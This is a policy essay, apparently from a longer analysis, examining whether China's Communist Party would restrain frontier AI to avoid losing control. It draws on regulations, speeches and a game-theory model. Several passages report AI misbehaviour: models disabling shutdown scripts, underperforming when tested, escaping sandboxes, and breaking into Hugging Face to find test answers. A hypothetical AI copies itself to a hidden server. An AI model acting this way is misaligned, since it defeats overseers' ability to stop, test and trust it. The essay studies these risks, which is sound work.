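Business Standard notes that Chen did not mention the calls by the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down frontier AI work. Puel observed that month that Chinese technology bosses and leaders had kept quiet about runaway AI while their American and European counterparts spoke up, and that the Party worried mostly about its hold on politics.

### Unemployment as a threat to the Party

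AI could weaken the Party in a way that none of the four senses of "controllable" covers. In August 2026, The Economist argued in an editorial that AI's spread through the economy could become a political problem for Chinese communism (summarised in Swedish in Stenlund 2026, *AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti*). Haulage firms already need fewer drivers because of AI, and AI helped to make most of the short television dramas that China produced in the first quarter of the year. Youth unemployment is around 15%, and more than 300 million people do gig work. Social tension could follow if AI removes jobs faster than ageing shrinks the workforce. The Economist thinks this would hurt China in particular, because an authoritarian government can push a technology through quickly but relies on social stability for its legitimacy.

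A lorry driver who loses his job this way is replaced by a system that does what its owner wants, so this is not loss of control. A government that fears unemployment can slow the use of AI in lorries and studios, tax AI companies or pay people an income. Chinese economists have discussed the last two, though Xi has resisted broad welfare payments. None of these measures would stop a laboratory from training a more capable model. A limit on frontier models would not save the driver's job either, because the systems that replace him already exist. So far officials have mostly encouraged the use of AI, which they see as a way to make up for a shrinking workforce. They have told local governments and state companies to put thousands of humanoid robots to work by the end of 2026.

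### Where the meaning changes

The chatbot rules, the crackdown on technology companies and the drive for Chinese chips are ways of controlling AI's output, its makers and its supplies. "Controlling AI" is fair shorthand for all three, but it doesn't include being able to stop an AI system. People who make the control argument often overlook this difference when they infer from such facts that the Party insists on controlling AI, and therefore that it will not tolerate AI that nobody can stop.

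An AI system could meet all the Party's requirements for control over content, companies and supply chains and still escape its operators' control. For example, a state-owned company with an active Party committee could train a system on Huawei chips, and the system could pass every content test, then copy itself to a server its operators don't know about, where nobody can find it.

Tegmark makes the same shift in his account of Musk's visit, treating a set of content rules as China's response to a warning about superintelligence.

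Officials also blur the line between controlling content and keeping AI under human control. *Strengthening Risk Awareness, Ensuring Safety and Controllability* (2026), a Xinhua commentary on Xi's speech published in July 2026, has a section on keeping AI "always under human control". It lists China's measures to that end, including an amended cybersecurity law that covers AI, special rules on deepfakes and generative AI, and ethical standards. The rules on deepfakes and generative AI control content, but the commentary presents them as proof of human control. It is unclear whether its reporters noticed the difference and ignored it, or thought that one led to the other.

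Pursuing supply-chain control gives China a reason to speed up AI development, because the sooner it builds its own chips and models, the sooner it can stop relying on American ones. An official who wants AI to be "independent and controllable" may therefore favour a pace that someone worried about humans losing control of AI would want to avoid.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Most Chinese AI rules are about censorship or industry, but this does not show that the Party is indifferent to loss of control. It could worry about that too and have written rules mainly for the problems it met first.

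The charge therefore weakens the evidence for the control argument but does not refute the argument. The version based on incentives still holds, since a party that wants to keep power has reason to dislike anything that could take it away. But the long record of Chinese regulation can no longer be cited as proof that the Party already acts on that reason in its approach to AI.

### Whether habits and institutions carry over

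Defenders of the argument can reply that institutions often outgrow the purpose for which governments built them. The CAC began as a regulator of online content and now issues guidance on loss of control. The chatbot rules have given it a register of models, a named company answerable for each, officials with testing experience, and the power to keep a product off the market. If the leadership decided that agents must pass a shutdown test, TC260 could add the requirement to a standard that companies already follow.

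Cybersecurity may offer more useful practices. Yun Xiaochun, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told reporters during cybersecurity week that AI's configuration and behaviour need continuous management, with checks before release and risk detection while a system runs. The People's Daily Online article that quotes him also treats the moderation of posts as AI *anquan*. Watching a running system for odd behaviour is much closer to human control than grading answers, and an alarm of this kind exposed ROME. The breadth of *anquan* may help, since it puts people who know how to contain a hostile program in the same meetings as people who write AI rules.

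The Party's ways of thinking about security may also carry over to AI. Party doctrine asks officials to practise "bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst case and deciding in advance what must not happen. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, applies it to AI in *From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance* (2025). Weng uses the Chernobyl nuclear disaster as a metaphor for what AI could do, and argues that earlier studies treated AI as an ordinary social risk, examining its processes and results but neglecting its source and later effects. Weng proposes safety thresholds, planning for worst cases and redundant safeguards, which engineers worried about loss of control also want. One student's paper is weak evidence of what the Politburo believes, but it shows that someone inside the Party's own school can become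 concerned about catastrophic AI accidents by applying its security doctrine, without borrowing the fear from abroad.

The reply is weaker where the old tools don't suit the task. A censor who can spot a veiled reference to 1989 has no special skill at reading the log of an AI agent's actions. The register also doesn't cover models that a laboratory has not released to the public. Officials who see hundreds of models pass may also assume that Chinese AI is under control in ways the tests never examined.

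Even where the reply succeeds, it supports some of the argument's premises more than others. A register and a power to block launches are relevant to whether the Party could make companies comply. They do not show that its leaders see runaway AI as a threat, because the same register would exist even if they had never thought about that risk. Evidence that they do would have to come from what they say about systems that act by themselves, or from requirements that make sense only for such systems, such as a test of whether an agent stops when told to.

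## Whether Chinese leaders see autonomous AI as a threat

The third premise of the control argument is that the Party's leaders see uncontrollable AI as a threat to their power. Official texts from 2023 to late 2026 show that they at least know AI could escape human control. Standards officials, Xi and the Party's main theoretical journal have all described this danger, in increasingly definite language. But they rarely connect it with the Party. Officials describe it as a threat to humanity, and they blame threats to Party rule on people who use AI.

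### The standards committee's warnings

The most detailed descriptions of the threat come from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that also wrote the chatbot tests. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), published on 9 September 2024, says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI will obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, calls this China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario. But saying that the scenario cannot be ruled out commits TC260 to very little.

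The second version, in September 2025, added that AI might make an unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and only then start gathering resources, copying itself and seeking power. If AI improves gradually, regulators can wait for a small accident and then tighten the rules, but after a sudden leap the first accident might involve a system that is already too capable to stop. TC260 also adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that this meant guarding against dangers to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

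In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. According to The Straits Times, these list "operational loss of control" among the security risks and tell developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour.

The third version followed on 14 September 2026, the day after Chen's essay on AI and political security. The CAC's announcement, 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the CAC as the supervising agency and lists research institutes and companies among the drafters. In 2024 the committee had imagined a future AI, but in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the drafters write that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend as it recursively improves itself. They call for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

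They also say that such systems may take permissions and outside resources they were not authorised to use in order to finish a task, deceive the people testing them, or refuse instructions. A boxed passage lists cases from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled their shutdown script and kept working. Others deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and some broke out of a closed environment into real systems. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI and to trust safety tests. The chatbot rules did not cover this kind of concern.

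Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Chinese officials and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, according to *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) also cites the passage on self-acceleration as a sign that Beijing acknowledges the risk.

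However, the framework is guidance from a technical committee, and its drafters call promoting AI innovation their "first priority". In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the third version, the officials and experts interviewed talked about polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and gaps in compliance testing, but none mentioned AI escaping control. So the framework is good evidence that regulators can discuss runaway AI in official documents and that specialists among them take it seriously, but weaker evidence of the Politburo's views.

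### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi's words carry far more authority but give much less detail. At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, he said that the technology brought "unprecedented" risks. In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, Wagner and his colleague Jason Zhou note that the leadership had not used that word about AI risks before, and that safety got a whole paragraph in the official report instead of the usual sentence or two. But Xi named no technology and described no scenario. Helen Toner of Georgetown University found no mention of AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo that day, specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition, and Toner took this as a sign that the leaders were not much interested in newer developments.

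Xi was more direct on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think. In the official English text, he called for constant work to "forestall loss of control" and for AI that is "always under human control". These quotations appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI compiled it to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate, so it naturally picked out the warnings. *China's Mythos Moment*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, judges that Xi had put technical AI safety on the highest policy agenda.

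Two months after Xi's speech, TC260 copied his sentences about early warning and human control almost word for word into the third version of its framework, under the principle of preventing loss of control. The committee had adopted that principle a year earlier, so Xi seems to have given political backing to an idea that specialists already held.

Xi also spoke of AI's "endogenous and derivative risks". TC260 uses these terms as technical categories, and its derivative risks include AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics and, at the extreme, the possibility that AI escapes human control. A regulator could therefore take the phrase as a reference to runaway AI, though to most of the audience it would sound like a stock phrase.

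The official press mostly did not treat Xi's question about thinking machines as a warning about autonomous AI. Xinhua's commentator wrote that AI should be humanity's "trusted tool", and a commentator on the *Qiushi* website illustrated the risks with biased algorithms, narrow news feeds and abuse of data. The state broadcaster's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (央视网, 2026), which a website of the Party's Propaganda Department republished, went through Xi's metaphors one by one and paired the question with his remark that AI is a new engine of economic growth.

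### *Qiushi* on the intelligence explosion

The escape of two American AI models got more attention. In July 2026, OpenAI's researchers were testing the models' hacking skills, and had relaxed their safety limits but barred them from the internet. The models got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. On 24 July, Zhong Yan, writing on the *Qiushi* website, compared them to a student who climbs out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

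Zhong's article on who should take the blame for a possible loss of control is surprisingly close to what a Western safety researcher might write. It explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips and cites Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10–20% chance of escaping control completely. It also gives the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Zhong reports a growing opinion that the risk is real, and concludes that China must never refuse to develop AI but should govern it faster, and that American policy is at fault for putting the market ahead of safety.

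The stronger warning appeared in the printed journal on 16 November, in an article on global AI governance signed Qing Yuan. The author discusses deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, then writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraint, which the author calls "more alarming". The same sentence includes the warning about an "intelligence explosion" and human survival.

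Readers disagree about how to translate the key term, *zhineng baofa*. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI improves itself in an accelerating loop. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a burst of progress. The context favours the stricter reading. Earlier in the article, Qing Yuan writes that AI can develop itself without human help and that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, and TC260 had written about recursive self-improvement two months before. Under either translation, the article describes a danger to human survival.

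Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the problem the article describes, and few of them would help against an AI with goals of its own. Qing Yuan wants to share safety tools, leave industry room to experiment, help poorer countries and begin cooperation in "low-sensitivity" areas such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Qing Yuan also calls for red lines that nobody may cross but does not say what they should be.

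### How the idea travelled from scientists to officials

Chinese scientists were discussing these dangers well before TC260 was. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces the interest of Huang Tiejun, chair of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to a 2015 article on a "superbrain" that might surpass the human brain. In 2023 Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, though he later argued for building better defences rather than slowing down.

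Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is the scientist with the most public platforms. MIRI records that he signed both the pause letter and the 2023 statement on extinction, and warned the United Nations Security Council that AI might wipe out humankind. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must always be able to press the stop button. So a Chinese official was talking about loss of control more than a year before the first framework.

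In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, printed a long conversation between Zeng and one of its commentators. In the Chinese text, 人民日报 (2026), Zeng argues that today's main method of teaching AI human values, which relies on feedback from people, will probably fail with a superintelligence. He says it would be better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into a danger it cannot come back from. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), ran under the heading "Better slow than sorry". Publishing the idea did not make it policy, as Beijing has since rejected American calls for a slowdown.

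Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and two Western scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023, bringing Chinese and foreign researchers together. In April 2025 Xi called AI a "global public good", a phrase that Singer, writing in DigiChina's forum, thinks came from a statement from the group's 2024 meeting in Venice. This is possible, but another contributor, Kevin Neville, points out that such language also fits China's wider diplomacy. The scientists also discuss dangers other than runaway AI. In the statement from their April 2026 meeting in London, they warned about people using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research.

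Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. It was founded in 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. MIRI says all three have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. Yao, for instance, has predicted that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Singer took Xi's use of the word "unprecedented" as a sign that the association was gaining influence, though he describes China's AI safety movement as a minority in technology policy.

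How much weight such statements deserve depends on how freely the speakers can talk. Logogram argues that prominent Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat messages they have been told to promote, but that they have considerable freedom until the leadership makes up its mind. Most of the statements it examines were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been a show for foreigners. It also finds some technical proposals vague, and suggests that a few experts may partly be trying to look far-sighted.

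Like Chen's silence about runaway AI, this history counts against the control argument, because the vocabulary came largely from scientists in contact with foreign colleagues and from accidents at American companies, rather than from officials concerned with political security. Britain's government, which has no monopoly on power to protect, hosted the first summit on AI safety in 2023 after hearing similar warnings from scientists. A defender of the argument could answer that the Party silences many scholars whose ideas it dislikes, and may have let these scientists speak and borrowed their words because a warning about losing control suited its outlook. Outsiders would find that hard to observe.

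### Danger to humanity, danger to the Party

Official texts allow a more direct test. If the control argument is right about how Chinese leaders think, some official text should describe autonomous AI as a danger to the Party, or at least to political security. The table compares the main passages on runaway AI with those on political and national security.

| Text | Source of the danger | What it endangers |
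|---|---|---|
| Framework, 2024 | AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power | Human control |
| Expert commentary on the 2025 framework | AI "breaking loose" | Human survival and development |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI outside human control | Not specified |
| TC260, September 2026 | AI that improves itself | Human foresight and control |
| Qing Yuan, November 2026 | AI with goals of its own | Human survival |
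| Chen, April 2026 | Rival powers that use AI in war | China's security |
| Chen, September 2026 | Hostile forces with deepfakes and automated accounts | Political security |

The April entry is Chen's *Qiushi* article on threats to China. According to a summary by Trivium China (2026), Chen describes AI as a military tool used to pick targets and wage "cognitive warfare".

The passages in which AI acts by itself do not mention the Party, and in the passages about the Party's or the country's security, people direct the AI. This is true even within Qing Yuan's article, where lawbreakers make the deepfakes and attack the power grids, while AI with its own goals threatens everyone alike. TC260's 2026 framework comes closest to connecting the two dangers, in a sentence that calls for prompt action against risks to citizens' rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. Party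 doctrine includes political security in national security, but the sentence lists national security separately from human survival and does not specify which AI risk would endanger which.

Foreign coverage can obscure which AI risks worry Chinese leaders. The essay by Chen, China's spy chief, was mostly about rumours, hackers and spies. But the subheading of The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026) states that AI could end Communist Party rule, which someone who had just read about Anthropic's warnings might take as fear of a rogue machine.

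Self-censorship must explain part of the gap. But Chen writes openly that AI endangers political security, so threats to Party rule are not taboo as such. A threat the Party could not defeat may still be unprintable. The police can arrest a rumour-monger, so an article about one ends with the state winning, unlike an article about a superintelligence that takes over the government.

A second reply is that Party doctrine treats the people's security and the Party's own as one, so anything that threatens human survival also threatens the Party, without anyone needing to say so. This would save the premise, but only by relying on a fear that every government shares.

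Given this comparison, the public record cannot be used to show that Chinese leaders fear being unseated by AI, though they may do so privately.

### Do Chinese leaders expect superintelligence?

Some specialists doubt that the leaders think much about superintelligence. Sheehan told Thompson in September 2026 that AI is by far the technology they care most about, but that Xi sees it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. The main policy of recent years, "AI+", combines AI with fields such as manufacturing and scientific research. In DigiChina's forum, the researcher Kristy Loke says Beijing expects to compete with the United States through wide use of AI rather than a race to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thinks the leadership sees falling behind as an existential threat.

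In the same forum, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute rejects the control argument outright. She finds that Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI, as long as whatever ends up being called AGI is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms.

Chinese ideas of how AGI will arrive may also make it less frightening. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose essay Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine it emerging slowly through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine sudden, rapid progress in software. She suggests that each country's view reflects what it already has, which is factories in China and chips in the United States. A robot learning to fold laundry gains experience only as fast as it can handle laundry, and inspectors can watch its mistakes, whereas a model that rewrites its own code might improve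 greatly within weeks without anyone outside the laboratory noticing.

But the official texts no longer match the picture Qian describes. TC260's references to a sudden leap and a self-accelerating trend, and Qing Yuan's to an explosion, all describe versions of the fast scenario. Chinese AI companies also increasingly talk about self-improving systems. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that the companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier.

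It is harder to tell whether Qing Yuan's article reflects the leadership's view or only the journal's. The byline gives no post, and the article contains no instructions. Party magazines have also printed the opposite view. In June 2026, Yang Jianlei wrote in the Party theory magazine *Hongqi Wengao* that AI is a tool without consciousness or judgement, and that panic about machines replacing people is a confusion that could lead to strategic mistakes. Zhang's People's Daily article on the same speech by Xi, published two weeks after the *Qiushi* article, did not mention human survival.

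The timing suggests another motive. The article appeared three days before Xi met President Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, and a danger that no country can handle alone supports China's case for global rules.

Sheehan can consistently rate the article as strong and doubt that the leaders are preoccupied with AGI, because his doubt is about how they generally think, while the article is a single text that came out two months later. The warning was also not an editorial oversight, since the journal's website published the passage again on 27 November, in a shorter piece on the obstacles to global governance. The leadership has most likely approved human extinction as a subject for discussion without adopting it as a reason for policy.

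In public statements, Beijing sounded warier of AI than Washington for part of 2026. In September, two months after Xi's speech, Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". On 20 November, the day after he met Xi, he said they agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The gap between their public positions had narrowed, mainly because Trump's had changed.

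## Whether the Party would give up an advantage to avoid the danger

The fourth premise of the control argument is that the Party's leaders would give up some economic or military advantage rather than build AI that might escape everyone's control. The argument needs this premise because people often run a risk they can see when avoiding it would mean giving up too much. The leaders have not yet had to make that choice in public, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from what the Party has given up for other kinds of control. The most direct evidence is from September 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies called for a slowdown and Beijing had to answer.

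### What the Party paid to control its technology companies

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, complained at a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks thought like pawnshops and that regulators were stifling innovation. Ma also controlled Ant Group, an online payment and lending company that was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, more than any previous listing, and valued Ant at over $300 billion. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

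The campaign that followed lasted about two years. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. They ordered app stores to remove Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after it had raised $4.4 billion in New York, and later fined it 8 billion yuan. In July 2021 the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, and New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring firms, laid off 60,000 people. Altogether, Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. In July 2023 Ant offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of its valuation before the halted sale.

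A government that does this to its most successful companies clearly cares a great deal about their obedience. It is less clear that it would give up as much to avoid runaway AI. Shareholders, many of them foreign, and employees bore most of the losses. But if the Party held back frontier AI while the United States kept developing it, the Party's own army and security services would fall behind.

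Political control was only one of the motives, and financial regulators with no stake in one-party rule might have done the same. Ant had arranged about 2 trillion yuan of loans and kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so in a slump the banks would have borne nearly all the losses. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators published draft rules that would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of each loan they made jointly with banks.

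The campaign also spared the industries that the Party thinks will decide its contest with the United States. Officials went after payments, taxis, tutoring and video games while they subsidised chip factories. They may have seen the campaign as a way to move talent and money into more important work, in which case they did not think they were giving up an advantage. They also eased off when the economy weakened. In April 2022, with Shanghai locked down against Covid, the Politburo promised to finish its "rectification" of internet platforms and start supporting them. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Xi invited Ma to a meeting of business leaders, which DeepSeek's founder also attended.

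### How the Party treats AI when it feels behind

In the 2023 rules on generative AI, the Party had to weigh control against progress in AI itself. The April draft, published when ChatGPT had just shown how far ahead the Americans were, would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were truthful and accurate. The final text, issued in July, required only "effective measures" to improve the data. It dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that had produced forbidden content. It also dropped fines of up to 100,000 yuan and a requirement that users give their real names, leaving both matters to other laws. New articles encouraged companies to innovate and share computing power.

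So the Party relaxed its rules within three months even on content, where its controls are most developed. But chatbots still had to uphold core socialist values, and the Party gave up little by dropping some requirements that were impossible to meet, since nobody can guarantee the truth of billions of web pages. The most important concession for loss of control was the exemption for models that companies do not offer to the public.

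By 2025 the Party was pushing AI into wide use. On 26 August the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which sets an adoption target for AI agents and new-generation smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers scientific research, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. In a short passage on safety, the State Council calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The risks it lists are opaque models, false answers and algorithmic discrimination. The latest Five-Year Plan also makes the use of AI a main strategy, and local governments offer AI businesses funding and lower rents, according to The News International.

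The AI Plus plan is weaker evidence of recklessness than it looks. A factory can save money with a model that has been public for a year, so a country can spread AI widely while holding back from training more capable systems. But the plan does not mention holding back, and provincial officials with adoption targets to meet have little reason to ask whether AI is moving too fast.

Some observers think the Party's habits already slow its AI, whether or not it means them to. *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), an article in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that the party-state itself imposed the biggest obstacles to China's AI ambitions. Its data laws put national security ahead of the free flow of data that developers need, and its demand for ideologically correct output makes Chinese models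 hard to export to democracies. The article calls the obsession with security a "straitjacket" that the Party can loosen at any time, and notes that Premier Li Qiang had already called for a "relaxed environment" for the AI industry.

Events since then suggest that censorship constrained Chinese AI less than it seemed to in 2024. DeepSeek's model came out a few months later. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Party-run Global Times, cites Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7%. Companies also learned to comply. When researchers at Fudan University tested how well Chinese models followed the official line, a model from ByteDance did best. The shortage of advanced chips has probably held Chinese AI back more than censorship has.

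Even where the Party's controls slow AI, they are poor evidence that the Party would give up an advantage to avoid the danger. Clumsy data rules might delay China's development of dangerous capabilities, and so make the country safer for a while, without any leader having chosen to give something up.

The Party seems to be knowingly giving up computing power. In 2025 the CAC told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying certain chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. A year later the United States was willing to license sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying there had been a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were trying to build their own. Bessent had reason to play down how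 much China wanted the chips, but if he is right, Beijing is accepting weaker AI now in return for control over its supplies later. The purpose of that sacrifice, however, is to let China develop AI faster in the long run.

### When a party that wants only power would gamble

A simple model shows why the Party's priorities do not settle whether it would hold back. Suppose that it cares about nothing except staying in power, and that it must either hold back from frontier AI or push ahead. Three numbers matter:

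- *s0* is its chance of keeping power if it holds back.
- *s1* is its chance of keeping power if it pushes ahead and its AI stays under control.
- *p* is the chance that, if it pushes ahead, its AI escapes control and ends its rule.

If the Party pushes ahead, it keeps power only if its AI does not escape, which has a chance of 1 − *p*, and nothing else brings it down, which has a chance of *s1*. Its overall chance is therefore (1 − *p*) × *s1*. Pushing ahead is the better choice when this is larger than *s0*, which is the same as saying that

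*p* < 1 − *s0*/*s1*.

The right-hand side is the largest risk of escape the Party would accept. The table gives it for *s1* = 0.95 and several values of *s0*. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Chance of keeping power if it holds back (*s0*) | Largest risk of escape it would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5% |
| 0.85 | 11% |
| 0.75 | 21% |
| 0.60 | 37% |

In the first row, China is secure without frontier AI, and even a modest risk of escape makes the Party hold back. In the last row, falling behind a rival looks so dangerous that the Party would accept a risk of more than one in three. The Party gives control the same priority in every row, and only its fear of being second changes. If the Politburo believed Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10–20% chance of escaping control completely, and thought that an escape would end the Party's rule, it would hold back in the first row and push ahead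 in the last two.

AI Plus could give the Party less reason to gamble on more AI, though its planners may not have intended this. If the wide use of existing models strengthened the economy and the state, and so raised *s0* from 0.60 to 0.85, the acceptable risk would fall from 37% to 11%, because the Party would feel safe with the AI it already had.

The model also helps with the first comparison, between the Party and a similar party less attached to its monopoly on power. A less attached party would also care about other things, such as the prosperity AI could bring. Suppose it valued those gains as much as a 0.10 increase in its chance of keeping power, and would get them only if the AI stayed under control. It would then accept a risk of up to 1 − *s0*/(*s1* + 0.10). When *s0* is 0.90, that limit is 14%, compared with 5% for a party that cares only about power, so the control argument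 holds in this comparison.

But a party willing to share power also has less to fear from a stronger America, because a foreign rival that encouraged the Chinese opposition would not threaten what it cares about most. If that raised its *s0* from 0.60 to 0.75, it would accept a risk of only 29%, compared with 37% for the party that puts power first. The priority on control can therefore make the Party warier if its leaders think more about what AI could earn, or bolder if they think more about what America could do to them.

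### What a rival changes

The United States is also building frontier AI, and an American system that escaped could end the Party's rule just as a Chinese one could. Suppose the chance of this is *r*, regardless of what China does. If the Party holds back, its chance of keeping power is (1 − *r*) × *s0*. If it pushes ahead, its chance is (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*) × *s1*. Both chances are multiplied by (1 − *r*), so the American risk changes neither the comparison between them nor the limit on *p*.

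The shared danger gives countries a reason to want everyone to stop, but no reason to stop alone. With *p* and *r* both at 10%, the chance that at least one system escapes is 19%. A Politburo that believed this and put *s0* at 0.60 would still push ahead, because its chance of keeping power would be 0.77 if it did and 0.54 if it held back alone.

Let *sJ* be the Party's chance of keeping power if both countries stop together. The Party prefers this to a race when *sJ* is greater than (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*) × *s1*, which is 0.77 when both risks are 10%. A joint stop would therefore have to leave the Party fairly secure, but it could leave the Party much less secure than winning a race without accidents would. If the Party is already safe enough to hold back alone, the joint stop must also be better than holding back alone. With *s0* at 0.90, for example, *sJ* must be above 0.81.

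An agreement that both sides prefer to a race can still fail. Suppose *sJ* is 0.80 and the United States has stopped. If China secretly broke the agreement, it would face only its own 10% risk, and its chance of keeping power would rise to 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. An American government that reasoned this way would also do better by cheating, so the agreement would hold only if each side could check on the other.

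### Where the model breaks down

The result about stopping alone depends on the assumption that Chinese restraint would not change the American risk. Tegmark and others think it might reduce that risk, because Washington cites competition with Beijing to justify its own speed. Suppose *r* is 10% if China holds back but 20% if China pushes ahead and the race intensifies. With *s0* at 0.60, the Party would then accept a risk of 29% from its own AI instead of 37%. With *s0* at 0.90, it would not push ahead at all, however safe it thought its own systems were. A party that believed its restraint could slow the Americans would therefore have a reason to stop first.

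A link between the two risks can also weaken the Party's case for restraint. Chinese and American developers use similar methods, so their systems may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, China's AI would escape only if America's had escaped too. The Party would then face no added danger from building it, and would push ahead whenever *s1* was larger than *s0*. An official who believes superintelligence will be uncontrollable everywhere or nowhere has less reason for restraint than one who thinks each country's safety depends on its own care.

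The model also treats the choice as a single decision, but companies train new systems every few months. If the Party accepted an independent 5% risk of an escape each year, the chance of an escape within ten years would be about 40%. Leaders who judged each step separately could therefore accept a total risk that they would have refused at the start.

Finally, nobody knows how likely the danger is. Sheehan describes Chinese leaders as judging new evidence without assuming that superintelligence is near, which suggests that they would put the probability close to zero for now. China's best systems are also some months behind the American ones, so any given danger should appear in the United States first. If so, the Party can push ahead for a while at little risk and still stop later, and its present behaviour does not show what it would do once the risk was clear.

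### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

In the late summer of 2026, American companies repeatedly reported that their models had overstepped their limits. On 9 September Anthropic said that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. On 12 September the company's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views.

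Amodei wanted a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would need China's cooperation. But according to another Global Times report, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), he thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could while keeping their companies' lead over China. He asked Washington for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for action against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). He told CBS News that the hardest dilemma would come if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

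Beijing answered on 14 September, the same day the CAC published TC260's warning that AI was already improving itself. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. Commentators in Global Times were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said no company would really slow down, because "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

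A refusal was predictable on the terms offered. Amodei proposed a slowdown that would keep China second, unlike the model's joint stop, in which both countries halt and the Party stays fairly secure. Suppose the slowdown halved the American risk from 10% to 5% but left the Party with a 0.60 chance of surviving as runner-up if that danger were avoided. Its overall chance would be 0.57, well below the 0.77 it could expect from a race with a 10% risk on each side. Even leaders who were seriously afraid of their own AI would have refused. Lian Jye Su of Omdia, a technology research firm, described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing had no interest in endangering after years spent closing the gap, according to The News International.

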